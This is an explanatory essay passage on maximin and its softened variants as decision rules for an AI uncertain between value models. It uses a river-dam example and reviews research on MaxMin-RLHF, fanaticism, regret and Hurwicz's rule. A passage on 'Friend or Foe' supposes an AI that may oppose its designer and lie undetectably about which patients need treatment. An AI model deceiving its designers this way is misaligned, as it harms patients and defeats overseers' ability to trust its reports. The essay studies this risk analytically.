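The sum runs over the value models v, and g is a function that always rises but rises more slowly at higher scores. One such function is g(x) = −e^(−kx), where a larger k gives more priority to low scores. In the river example, the rule selects the small dam when k is below about 0.1 and repair of the old works when k is higher. At k = 0.2, adding twelve more models with Welfare's scores is enough to switch the choice from repair to the small dam. The choice again depends on how many models gain and by how much.

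However, gains to better-off people add up without limit, so trivial gains to enough of the best-off can still outweigh a serious loss to the worst-off. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne raise this objection to prioritarianism in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. If the scores belonged to people and k were 0.2, one person's fall from 2 to −50 would be justified if about 20 billion people, each at 60, gained a single point. That is more people than there are, so the objection may matter more in theory than in practice, but a smaller k would quickly reduce the number needed.

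Fleurbaey and colleagues ask whether any ranking could avoid both extremes. They want a gain to the worst-off to outweigh a sufficiently small loss to each of the best-off, however many there are. They also want large enough gains to everybody else to outweigh a sufficiently small loss to one person. No ranking can satisfy both demands along with weak Pareto, replication invariance and a ban on ranking options in a circle.

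Dropping replication invariance makes the two demands compatible. One rule that then satisfies both doubles the weight with each step down the ranking, so three scores get weights of 1, 2 and 4 from highest to lowest. In the river example, the small dam scores 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 and repair scores 10 + 10 + 8 = 28, so the AI chooses the small dam, which looks like a sensible compromise. But if the designer lists each value model twice, the weights run from 1 to 32, and the small dam scores 180 while repair scores 186. The AI then chooses repair only because the list was duplicated, which is even harder to defend with value models than with people.

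### Leben's crash algorithm

People have had the same argument about self-driving cars, where the scores do belong to people. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposes that a car facing an unavoidable crash should estimate each person's probability of survival under each possible action, then do what a self-interested person would agree to from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. Leben takes from Rawls the assumption that such a person would use maximin.

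*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a summary of Leben's paper, describes a case with one passenger and four pedestrians. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance. Anyone the car does not endanger has a 0.99 chance. The algorithm compares the lowest probability for each action, 0.05 for braking and 0.01 for swerving, and chooses the action with the higher one, so the car hits the four pedestrians. If the lowest probabilities tie, the algorithm compares the next-lowest, as leximin does, and if everything ties it chooses at random.

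Swerving would leave 3.97 survivors on average, and braking leaves 1.19. Under the rule, the car brakes, which raises the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points but leaves nearly three fewer survivors on average. If the pedestrians' chance were 0.01 and the passenger's 0.05, the car would swerve. Whether it endangers one person or four therefore depends on a small difference between two estimates, which a car could easily get wrong.

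The algorithm could also reward carelessness, since it gives the most protection to the person least likely to survive a collision. It would drive a passenger into the wall if they had bought a car with better crash protection and raised their chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.06. Leben answers that such dilemmas are rare and that precautions help the rest of the time. He adds that the result may seem less counterintuitive to someone who really did not know which of the five people they would be, and that any moral rule followed consistently will produce some counterintuitive results.

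That appeal to the veil is open to challenge. Someone who thought they had an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 79 per cent chance of survival if the car swerved and a 24 per cent chance if it braked. Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's proposal using the Archimedean property from expected utility theory, which says that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you would accept some small enough chance of C to get A instead of B. For example, most people will drive across town for a better dinner despite a tiny risk of dying on the way. A person who judged the trip by its worst outcome would stay at home, and it is not clear why the veil should make self-interested people choose like that.

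Keeling also notes that Rawls's parties distribute primary goods, which are things people want whatever else they want. Survival is plausibly a primary good, but a probability of survival may be only a gamble on getting one. The car hits four people to protect one only because leximin is applied to probabilities. If it were certain who would live and who would die, leximin would save the greater number. Someone would die whichever way the car went, so leximin would compare the next-worst outcomes, which would be another death if the car braked and survival if it swerved.

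Later engineers gave maximin a smaller role. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses it alongside equality and the average risk to all road users. Its version is based on the greatest possible harm to anyone, regardless of how likely a collision is, whereas Leben's use of probabilities partly accounts for likelihood.

### MaxMin-RLHF

The most influential test of maximin on groups of people used language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. If 90 per cent of the people prefer one kind of answer, a single reward model will mostly reflect their taste.

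Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that this puts a floor under how badly a single reward model must serve a group with distinctive preferences, and that the floor rises as the group's share of the population falls. Their alternative trains a separate reward model for each group and chooses the policy π that solves:

maximise over π: (the minimum over groups u of R_u(π)) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

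R_u(π) is the average reward that group u's model gives to the policy's answers. The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the original language model. Developers rarely know who belongs to which group, so the method starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the model that best predicts that user's choices, retrains each model on its assigned users, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each step of the final training improves the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

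A small experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four-fifths of the simulated users wanted positive reviews and one-fifth wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so one policy could please both groups.

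The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. Chakraborty and colleagues built three tests, each with two groups with opposing tastes, and compared MaxMin-RLHF with single reward models trained on different mixtures of the groups. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 judging by each group's tastes. Group B is the minority in the 10:1 mixture.

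| Test | Group A: MaxMin | Single, 1:1 | Single, 10:1 | Group B: MaxMin | Single, 1:1 | Single, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 model, and the majority lost nothing. Across the 2:1, 6:1 and 10:1 mixtures, the majority did worse under MaxMin-RLHF in only three of twelve comparisons, and never by much more than a point. Differences that small mean little because the test used only 50 instructions.

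These figures support maximin against the aggregation objection less than they seem to. Chakraborty and colleagues describe training the separate reward models on users split evenly between the groups, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 model, where group B's advantage shrinks to between 2 and 8 points. MaxMin-RLHF also beat that model for group A in all three tests. Protecting the group with the lowest reward cannot easily explain a gain for both groups. More likely, two separate reward models predicted people's choices better than one blended model. In the P1 test, a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture predicted the minority's choices only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The baselines do not include a policy trained on the average of the two separate rewards, which would be needed to show what using the minimum contributed.

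### Work since MaxMin-RLHF

In September 2025, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) described MaxMin-RLHF as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences. *SharedRep-RLHF* also asks whether the method stays fair when the minority is very small, which the results from the evenly split users could not show. A small minority supplies few comparisons, so the reward model that matters most to the policy may be the least accurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* therefore tries to use everybody's data to learn what the groups have in common, on the view that different groups' preferences often reflect the same underlying values.

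Other successors change the objective. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min training as the limit of a family of rules as a parameter p goes to minus infinity. It also considers giving each group a target and minimising a weighted sum of the squared distances from those targets. With equal weights, one group that misses its target by 10 counts as much as a hundred groups that each miss by 1. This resembles prioritarianism, because large shortfalls get extra weight but enough small ones can still outweigh them. *MPO* (2025) cites practical limitations of both MaxMin-RLHF and a rival method that gives each reward a fixed weight, and proposes mixing preferences after training. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to make each group's influence proportional to its size, regardless of how badly the current policy serves it.

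Research in 2026 has continued to find problems with averaging but has not settled on maximin as the solution. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes that a single averaged objective systematically under-serves minorities, and recommends keeping their preferences separate while the reward is being learned. The resulting rewards could then be combined under almost any rule. The study used controlled data and fixed groups, and did not measure the effects in a deployed system.

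*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines which groups gain and lose under each way of combining preferences. It covers utilitarian rules, rules that limit the harm to anyone, and strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. MaxMin-RLHF is vulnerable to misreporting, for much the same reason that Leben's car rewards fragile passengers, because a group that exaggerates its dissatisfaction can become the worst-served group on paper and control the training. The paper's main example of a strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which picks one participant by lottery and follows only that person's preferences, so everyone else has no say.

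## How much can an improbable value model dictate, and can the rule be softened?

Maximin's choice doesn't depend on how many value models favour an option, or on how improbable the opposing model is, unless the AI has ruled that model out. Suppose the river AI's credence in Nature falls from 2 per cent to one in a million, while the ratio of its credences in Welfare and Consent stays the same. The expected choiceworthiness of the large dam rises to 65.1, compared with 8.1 for repair. Under maximin, the AI still chooses repair, giving up 57 points to avoid an expected loss under Nature of about 0.00005 points. If its credence in Nature falls to zero, Nature drops out of the plausible set and the AI chooses the small dam, whose lowest score is then 20.

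### The job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi raised this objection against Rawls. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, he imagines someone in New York with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, which is worse than having a poor job, so maximin recommends staying in New York, however safe the flight is and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

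Harsanyi calls this a failure of continuity. His requirement concerns small changes in probability, whereas leximin's failure concerned small changes in scores. The option maximin picks can change when the chance of a crash rises from zero to one in a billion, and then it stays the same all the way up to certainty.

Harsanyi also argued that people who use maximin implicitly rely on probabilities. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if that result had a probability of at least one half. Someone who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome had a probability of one, or close to it. This is slightly too strong for the river AI, because a credence in Nature of about 84 per cent would be enough to justify repair, but a designer whose credence is 2 per cent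 can hardly accept 84 per cent either.

Rawls replied to two of Harsanyi's other examples, though not to the flight. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. In the other example, a society can spend its surplus either on teaching higher mathematics to a gifted student or on training that would help a severely disabled person only slightly. Rawls's principle, maximin, favours the worse-off person in both cases. Harsanyi quotes Rawls's reply that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which does not apply to how a doctor treats patients or a university its students.

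Harsanyi thought this was a poor defence, because anyone can enlarge the examples. When a government decides whether scarce medical staff should go to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, it affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked how many people must be affected before a case counts as macro rather than micro, and why morality should change at that number.

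The flight example differs because it tests maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. Rawls had separated that rule from his standard of distribution, and his conditions for using it exclude the flight anyway, since there are good statistics on air accidents and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. An AI designer has a harder time answering the objection, because the proposal for AI is to use maximin as a rule for uncertain choices, and to use it for decisions such as whether to dam one river, which are closer to a doctor's decisions than to the choice of a constitution.

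### A robot in a burning building

Philosophers call it fanaticism when a model with very low credence determines a decision because its scores are extreme. Szabo and colleagues define the idea mathematically and illustrate it with a small firefighting robot in a smoke-filled hallway.

A robot is fighting a fire and has time for only one of two rooms. Human firefighters are about five minutes away. Through an open door on the right, the robot sees a person who has collapsed and will die unless it controls the flames. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and the robot estimates a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside. Under a utilitarian theory, the robot should choose the left room, where it would save two people on average. Under a deontological theory, which is based on duties, it must save the person it can see is in danger.

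| Option | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Deontology (0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −10,000 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −1,000 |

Both expected choiceworthiness and maximin send the robot to the right, so deontology determines the choice with a credence of only 1 per cent. The two rules differ only at much lower credences. Below about one chance in 9,000, the 9,000-point gap under deontology no longer outweighs the one-point gap under utilitarianism, so expected choiceworthiness switches to the left room, while maximin still selects the right room however low the credence.

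The scores are stipulated, so someone could object that a sensible designer would shrink the deontological ones. Szabo and colleagues reply that the large numbers represent the force of a strict duty, and that real moral views involve stakes this large. International law, for example, forbids torture even when it is the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### When is a rule fanatical?

An improbable model can sometimes decide a case quite reasonably. Suppose two theories with equal credence disagree about the two rooms by equal amounts, and a third theory with a credence of 1 per cent prefers the right. Letting the third theory break the tie seems fair enough. Szabo and colleagues therefore define fanaticism as a general weakness in a rule, in three steps:

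- A group of models is dominant if the rule ranks the options just as it would with that group alone, and the remaining models on their own would have produced a different ranking.
- A rule is k-fanatical if, for any set of models and any set of options, someone could add new models with a total credence of at most k that would be dominant.
- A rule is Pascalian, after Pascal's wager, if it is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5, however small.

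They prove that maximin is Pascalian by adding a model that scores every option below the lowest score any existing model gives to any option, and that puts the rule's current favourite last. The new model then supplies every option's lowest score, so it alone determines the ranking. In the river example, the lowest score is −50. If a new model gave repair −52 and every other option −51, the AI would rank repair last, even if the new model's credence were one in a billion.

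Expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian too, but an improbable model controls it by scoring the options far apart. The proof for this rule spaces out the new model's scores in proportion to one divided by its credence, so that the low credence cancels out. To make the river AI prefer doing nothing to building the large dam, a one-in-a-million model has to score doing nothing nearly 63 million points higher. The new model in the maximin proof has only one point between its best and worst options. It gains control by scoring every option low, so a theory can dictate under maximin even if it implies that almost nothing is at stake. Harsanyi's charge therefore counts against both rules, but more strongly against maximin.

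### Why maximin ignores optimists

Szabo and colleagues also describe an optimistic version of deontology, which scores the left room at 1,000 and the right room at 2,000. The lowest scores now come from utilitarianism, −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so maximin sends the robot left. Expected choiceworthiness still sends it right, by 18.02 to 9.01. Under maximin, the optimistic theory would not affect the choice even if the robot were 99 per cent sure of it.

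So maximin gives unlimited influence to models that give low scores and none to models that give high ones. This might be defensible if high scores always meant that a model's values were easy to satisfy, but how high they are depends on where the designer sets zero. Adding 11,000 to both scores of the original deontological theory would remove its influence on maximin's choice, even though the theory would still score the right room 9,000 points higher.

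### Trimming the extreme scores

A few extreme values can distort an average, and Szabo and colleagues borrow two remedies from statistics. The trimmed mean sorts the models by the score they give an option. It removes models from the bottom as long as their total credence is at most k, does the same at the top, and takes the credence-weighted average of the rest. With k at 0.1, the firefighting robot discards deontology and goes to the left room. The weighted median uses only the middle score, which has at most half the credence on either side.

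The trimmed mean is provably not fanatical for credences up to k, but it is fanatical for any credence above k. Trimming therefore lets the designer choose where fanaticism begins but does not eliminate it. The weighted median is not fanatical at any credence below one half.

Both remedies work by ignoring what is at stake. In the river example, Welfare has a credence of 0.60, so its score is always the median and the AI builds the large dam. Consent has a credence of 0.38, but even if it gave the large dam −1,000,000, the AI's choice would not change. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback of avoiding fanaticism this way, and they favour moderate trimming as a compromise. In the river example, however, every permitted value of k still leads to the large dam. Trimming corrects an average that is too sensitive to extremes, but someone drawn to maximin wants to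 protect against the low extreme.

### Keeping only the probable models

A more cautious designer could use credences to decide which models enter the plausible set, then apply maximin to those models. Suppose the river AI adds models in order of credence, highest first, until their combined credence reaches at least 95 per cent. Welfare and Consent together reach 98 per cent, so the AI leaves out Nature. The lowest scores are then 10 for the large dam, 20 for the small one, 5 for repair and 0 for doing nothing, so the AI builds the small dam. If the threshold is 99 per cent, the AI includes Nature and repairs the old works.

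*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that is unsure how the world works. Each of its hypotheses, called world-models, predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will receive after each action. The agent updates the probability of each world-model as evidence comes in. At each step, it selects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever selected world-model is worst for that policy. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human, and does so less often over time.

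Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any event within a broad class, designers can set the fraction β high enough to make it almost certain that the agent will never cause that event for the first time, even if they don't know how to describe the event. The theorem assumes that the true world-model is on the agent's list. The agent would also take far too much computation to build, though approximations might keep some of its caution.

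Evidence also makes the choice of β less important for Cohen and Hutter's agent. They prove that all the world-models it keeps eventually make the same predictions as the true one. But if the river AI's value models agree about every observable fact, its records of floods and fish will leave the credence in Nature at 0.02 forever, and the choice between 95 and 99 per cent will never become less important.

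A cutoff also makes a value model's influence jump suddenly. With the cutoff at 95 per cent, Nature has no influence on the river AI if the AI's credence in it is 4.9 per cent, but can rule out any dam if that credence is 5.1 per cent. In Szabo and colleagues' terms, the cutoff blocks fanaticism below 5 per cent and permits it at or above that level.

The AI's choice also depends on how the designer divides up the models. Suppose the designer splits Consent into 38 slightly different theories about who has to agree, each with a credence of 0.01 and nearly the same scores. Consent's total credence is unchanged and Nature's is still 0.02, but Nature is now the second most probable model on the list. It therefore enters the set at a 95 per cent cutoff, and the AI repairs the old works.

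### Averaging the worst few per cent

Financial analysts often judge an investment by its average result in the worst few per cent of cases. They call this measure conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall. For value models, the AI fills the worst 5 per cent of credence with the models that score an option lowest, and averages their scores. On the river, Nature supplies 2 of the 5 percentage points for every option that changes anything, and Consent supplies the other 3:

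| Option | Calculation | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Large dam | (2 × −50 + 3 × 10) / 5 | −14 |
| Small dam | (2 × −5 + 3 × 20) / 5 | 10 |
| Repair | (2 × 2 + 3 × 5) / 5 | 3.8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The small dam ranks first. Nature still gets 40 per cent of the weight in each average, far more than its credence, but its low score alone can no longer rule out an option. Splitting Consent into 38 versions makes no difference, because the same scores fill the same 3 percentage points.

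Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use this measure to train robots that are unsure which reward function a human demonstrator had in mind. They prefer it to a simple quantile, the score that an option reaches or beats with 95 per cent probability, because a quantile doesn't reflect how bad the scores beyond the cutoff are. In the river example, the small dam's quantile is 20, and it would still be 20 if Nature's score for that dam were −5,000. The average of the worst 5 per cent would fall from 10 to −1,988.

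Because the tail average responds to extreme scores, it also brings back the problem of fanaticism. With a probability of one in a million, Nature could make the AI prefer repair to the small dam by scoring the dam below about −750,000. Under expected choiceworthiness, the score would have to be below about −36 million. A pessimistic model can therefore determine the AI's choice more easily under the tail average than under expected choiceworthiness, though much less easily than under maximin.

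Javed and colleagues soften the rule further by mixing the tail average with the ordinary one. Their robot maximises:

λ × (average reward) + (1 − λ) × (average of the worst 1 − α)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and an α of 0.95 means the worst 5 per cent. In one simulation, a robot could take a short cut through grey areas, which was worth 5 on average but had a 5 per cent chance of losing 500. The robot drove straight through them when λ was high and almost entirely around them when λ was low. Training became unstable when λ was near 0. The robot with λ at 0 was trying to maximise only the tail average, but it did worse on both that and the overall average than the robot with λ at 0.2.

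A second simulation suggests that hedging can help even when nobody cares about the worst case for its own sake. Javed and colleagues showed a robot three pairs of demonstrations to teach it to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. The demonstrations left it unclear whether the human wanted the robot to collect rubbish or just to stay in the white area. A robot that maximised average reward across its hypotheses collected 1.6 pieces per episode, while one that used the mixture collected 8.4 and spent less time in the grey border. Many of the hypotheses penalised being in the white area, so the robot using the mixture could not score well under them by just staying there.

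This is good evidence for hedging between reward functions, but it doesn't compare the tail average with maximin over the same reward hypotheses. Javed and colleagues cite earlier findings that maximin can be too pessimistic. They class GAIL, an imitation technique and one of the five rival methods in this test, as a maximin approach. But GAIL learned only from the better demonstration in each pair and did not use the hypotheses that guided the cautious robot. Their results also don't help much in choosing λ. For the rubbish robot they reported results at 0.8, the best setting they found, but they used 0.15 for a robot arm and 0.3 for a boxing game. With the worst 5 per cent as the tail, the river AI would build the large dam at 0.8 and the small one at either of the other settings.

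### A tail of cases instead of theories

In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) apply the same financial measure to machine ethics, but the tail consists of the decisions with the lowest ethics scores. They score each decision about a university applicant or a loan by combining consequences, intentions and principles, using weights chosen by the user. Penalising the tail protects against the morally worst cases under one blend of theories, so it would not help an AI that had chosen the wrong blend.

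Aijaz and colleagues added the penalty to a neural network and varied θ, the share of cases it covers. On the admissions data, accuracy was 98.3 per cent without the penalty, 97.4 per cent with θ at 0.05, 94.1 per cent at 0.08 and 58.2 per cent at 1.0. On the loan data, accuracy fell from 91.9 to 79.5 per cent over the same range. They see the small loss at low settings as a benefit, since the user can add some moral consideration without losing much accuracy. But they report no separate measure of whether the decisions became more ethical, and high accuracy may only mean that the network hardly changed. Their formula also calculates the penalty from ethics scores fixed before training, without using the network's predictions, so it is unclear how the penalty could improve those predictions.

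The tests therefore show little about the value of moral tail averages. Aijaz and colleagues recommend adjusting θ to how critical the field is, and they expect real applications to rely on a team of ethicists to choose it and the other settings.

### Judging options by regret

Minimax regret softens maximin without using credences. In the river example, it picks the small dam, whose largest regret is 40, meaning it scores at most 40 points below the best option whichever value model is right.

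Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the rule to an agent that knows only upper and lower limits on each reward. They note that Savage suggested the rule without endorsing it. They prefer it to maximin because a reward function counts against a policy only if some other policy would have done better under it. A model that gives every option a terrible score creates no regret, because no option would score well under it. This blocks the method used in the maximin proof, where a model determines the AI's choice simply by scoring everything below −50.

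In tests on 20 small, randomly generated problems, the policies chosen by regret were much closer to the true optimum than those chosen by maximin. The agent could ask the user whether a particular reward was above some number. When it also used regret to choose its questions, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. After the first few questions, it also achieved a better worst case than the maximin agents, because it asked about the rewards that mattered most. That better worst case reflects the quality of the questions more than the merits of regret as a rule for a single choice.

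Minimax regret is still open to fanaticism, but from improbable models with large gaps between their scores, whether those scores are high or low. For example, Nature's regret for the small dam is 7 points. If the designer multiplies Nature's scores by 13, that regret becomes 91, which is more than Welfare's regret of 90 for repair, so the AI repairs the old works. It would make the same choice at any credence in Nature above zero.

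The rule can also change the AI's choice when someone adds or removes an option the AI would reject. Suppose the engineers propose a giant dam that scores 120 under Welfare, −40 under Consent and −200 under Nature. The AI rejects the giant dam because its largest regret is 202. But the proposal raises the best available Welfare score from 100 to 120, which increases the small dam's largest regret from 40 to 60. The large dam's largest regret comes from Nature and remains 52, so the AI switches from the small dam to the large one.

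A defender could say that new options change what there is to regret. That is plausible for a person who has to live with knowing what they missed. It is less plausible for the farmer, who would lose land to the large dam because of a plan that everybody rejected. Anyone who wanted the large dam would also have a reason to propose the giant one.

### Mixing the best case with the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed another compromise in 1951. His rule scores an option as h times its best result plus (1 − h) times its worst, where h measures the chooser's optimism. Setting h to zero gives maximin. With h at 0.3, the large dam scores −5, the small dam 14.5, repair 4.4 and doing nothing 0.

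This makes the rule less pessimistic, but even a model with very low credence can control the decision. An optimistic model can now do so by giving one option an enormous score, and a pessimistic model can still do so by giving very low ones. Consent has no influence despite its credence of 0.38, because its score is never the highest or the lowest for any option that changes the river.

Hurwicz's mixture makes more sense where the best and worst cases correspond to something definite. In *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a designer must decide how much patient data to give an AI that may share the designer's aims or oppose them. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. With no further information, the designer does best by treating nobody.

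Now the designer gives the AI a new fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. At best, the smaller group is exactly those who need treatment and the AI honestly reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. At worst, the AI claims that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do. That claim fits the known overall rate of 40 per cent, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the whole larger group and gets −0.6. Sharing the data is better than withholding it if the weight on the best case is above 0.6.

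Fudenberg and Liang consider designers who weigh best and worst cases in this way, along with a variant that draws directly on Hurwicz. Their weight has a natural interpretation, since a designer who is more confident that the AI is aligned should put more weight on the best case. The river AI's h has no such meaning, because the AI already has credences for Welfare, which gives the highest scores, and Nature, which gives the lowest, and h would replace those credences with a number that doesn't measure anything about either model.

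### What could justify a cutoff?

Most of these softened rules have a setting that takes the river AI from the large dam to repair:

| Setting | Large dam | Small dam | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence the plausible set must exceed | Below 60% | 60% to 98% | 98% or more |
| Share of credence in the tail average | Above 52% | 3% to 52% | Below 3% |
| Hurwicz's weight on the best case | Above 0.53 | 0.12 to 0.53 | Below 0.12 |

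The small dam wins over a wide range of tail sizes on each row, so a designer may not have to defend an exact figure. Someone who thinks 5, 10 and 20 per cent are all reasonable can build the small dam without choosing between them.

The obvious justification for the plausible set is that, if the credences are sound, a 95 per cent set leaves out the right model at most one time in twenty. But that figure is a statistical convention and doesn't reflect how much harm the AI might do when the right model is left out. A one-in-twenty risk of choosing a slightly worse repair plan matters little, while the same risk of destroying a species is serious. A designer who tolerates less risk when the stakes are higher is already weighing credence against stakes, which the cutoff was supposed to make unnecessary.

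The size of the tail and Hurwicz's weight look more like attitudes to risk. Buchak's advice to be as risk-avoidant as is reasonable when choosing for others could help to set them, and a designer who followed it would at least have to defend the choice as a moral one. Fairness offers less support for softening the rule, because if the 0.02 on Nature means that 2 per cent of the public believe in it, a 95 per cent cutoff protects everyone except the minority who most need it.

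Any doubt about the credences also carries over to the rules that use them. A tail average favours repair over the small dam only if the tail is less than about one and a half times Nature's credence. That means a tail below 3 per cent if the credence is 2 per cent, but below 29 per cent if it is 20 per cent, so the usual tail of 5 or 10 per cent would favour repair only in the second case. A designer who cannot tell 2 per cent from 20 per cent therefore can't rely on a tail average to give a stable answer, and that kind of ignorance was one of the main reasons for considering maximin. Minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule do not need credences, but for the same reason they can't prevent a one-in-a-million model from determining what happens to the river.

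## Can a maximin agent learn what people value?

An AI that can ask people questions might find out which value model is right, and would then have less need to compromise between models. Taylor gives an example in which maximin allows the AI to learn this way. Two utility functions, v1 and v2, are plausible, and the AI has three options. The first scores 5 under v1 and 0 under v2, the second scores 0 under v1 and 5 under v2, and the third is a compromise that scores 3 under both. With no further information, maximin picks the compromise.

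Now suppose the AI first receives a signal that points to the correct function 75 per cent of the time. A policy of following the signal scores 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 on average, whichever function is correct. That is better than 3, so a maximin AI chooses this policy. It would do so for any signal that is right more than 60 per cent of the time. With three independent signals, each right 75 per cent of the time, it could follow the majority and guarantee an average of about 4.2.

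The AI doesn't need credences in v1 and v2 for this, only how likely each signal is if v1 is correct and if v2 is correct. Taylor compares the approach to frequentist statistics, where a method is judged by how well it performs under each hypothesis. But the guarantee applies only to the average score, and a quarter of the time the AI follows a wrong signal and scores 0 where the compromise would have scored 3.

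### When the right answer is worth nothing

Even a perfect answer about which model of human values is right may have no value under maximin. Without an answer, the most an AI can guarantee with a single option is max_a min_v v(a), where v(a) is the value of option a under model v. With one, it can pick the best option for whichever model is right, so it can guarantee min_v max_a v(a). The answer raises the guarantee from 3 to 5 in Taylor's example, but leaves it at 2 in the river example.

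Suppose an infallible adviser offers to tell the river AI which of its three value models is right. The AI would then build the large dam for a score of 100 under Welfare, build the small dam for 20 under Consent, or repair the old works for 2 under Nature. The lowest of these scores is 2, and the AI can guarantee at least that by repairing the works without asking. A maximin AI would therefore turn the adviser down if asking lowered its score under Nature by a hundredth of a point. An AI that maximised expected choiceworthiness would give up as much as 4.84 points for the answer, because knowing it would raise the AI's average score from 62.8 to 67.64.

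Maximin can also overvalue an answer. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) describes two actions that each gain 1 in a different state and lose 1 in the other. Knowing the state raises the guaranteed result from −1 to 1, an improvement of 2, but an agent with a definite probability for each state would expect to gain at most 1 from knowing it. The discrepancy disappears if the maximin agent can toss a coin to choose between the actions, because that already guarantees an average of 0, so knowing the state improves the guarantee by only 1.

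### Reconsidering after the answer

Taylor's AI benefits from the signal because it chooses a whole policy before the signal arrives. Suppose it waits instead, sees a signal for v1, and applies maximin again. The other function is now less likely but still possible, and following the signal scores 0 under it. The AI therefore takes the compromise, as it would have without the signal.

More signals would not help an AI that starts by allowing every credence in v1 from 0 to 1. Some of those credences are so extreme that no amount of imperfect evidence brings them near the middle, so the range is still 0 to 1 after a thousand signals. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) discusses this problem under the name "belief inertia".

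Ruling out the extremes makes learning possible. If the AI's credences in v1 initially range from 0.1 to 0.9 and each signal for v1 triples the odds, the lowest credence rises to 0.25 after one signal, 0.5 after two and 0.75 after three. The worst-case value of following the signals is five times the lowest credence, so the AI abandons the compromise after three signals in a row.

Statisticians have looked for a starting point, called near-ignorance, that leaves the probability of each outcome completely open but still lets data narrow it. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that learning can become impossible from this starting point when the data are imperfect signs of what the statistician wants to know, as a medical test is an imperfect sign of illness. This can happen even if the chance of an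 error is tiny. People's answers are imperfect signs of what they value, so a designer who wants an AI to learn from them can't safely leave the probabilities completely open, and has to rule out some extreme credences.

### How an answer can make things worse

Information can also do harm. Suppose a bet on a fair coin pays 3 for heads and loses 2 for tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, so a maximin agent accepts it. Before the agent sees the coin, someone tells it only whether the coin "matches" an unrelated proposition Q. The coin matches if it landed heads and Q is true, or tails and Q is false. The agent's credence in Q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

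If the coin matches, heads is as likely as Q, so the probability of heads now lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If the coin doesn't match, heads is as likely as Q being false, which gives the same range. Either way, the worst-case value of the bet falls to 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5, and the agent refuses it. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.5 not to be told whether the coin matches.

This kind of spread, in which a probability becomes less precise whatever the agent learns, is called dilation. Here it leads to dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent makes a plan and later prefers to break it. Betting regardless of the message guarantees 0.5, but the agent knows it won't bet once it hears either message. The information therefore has a value of −0.5.

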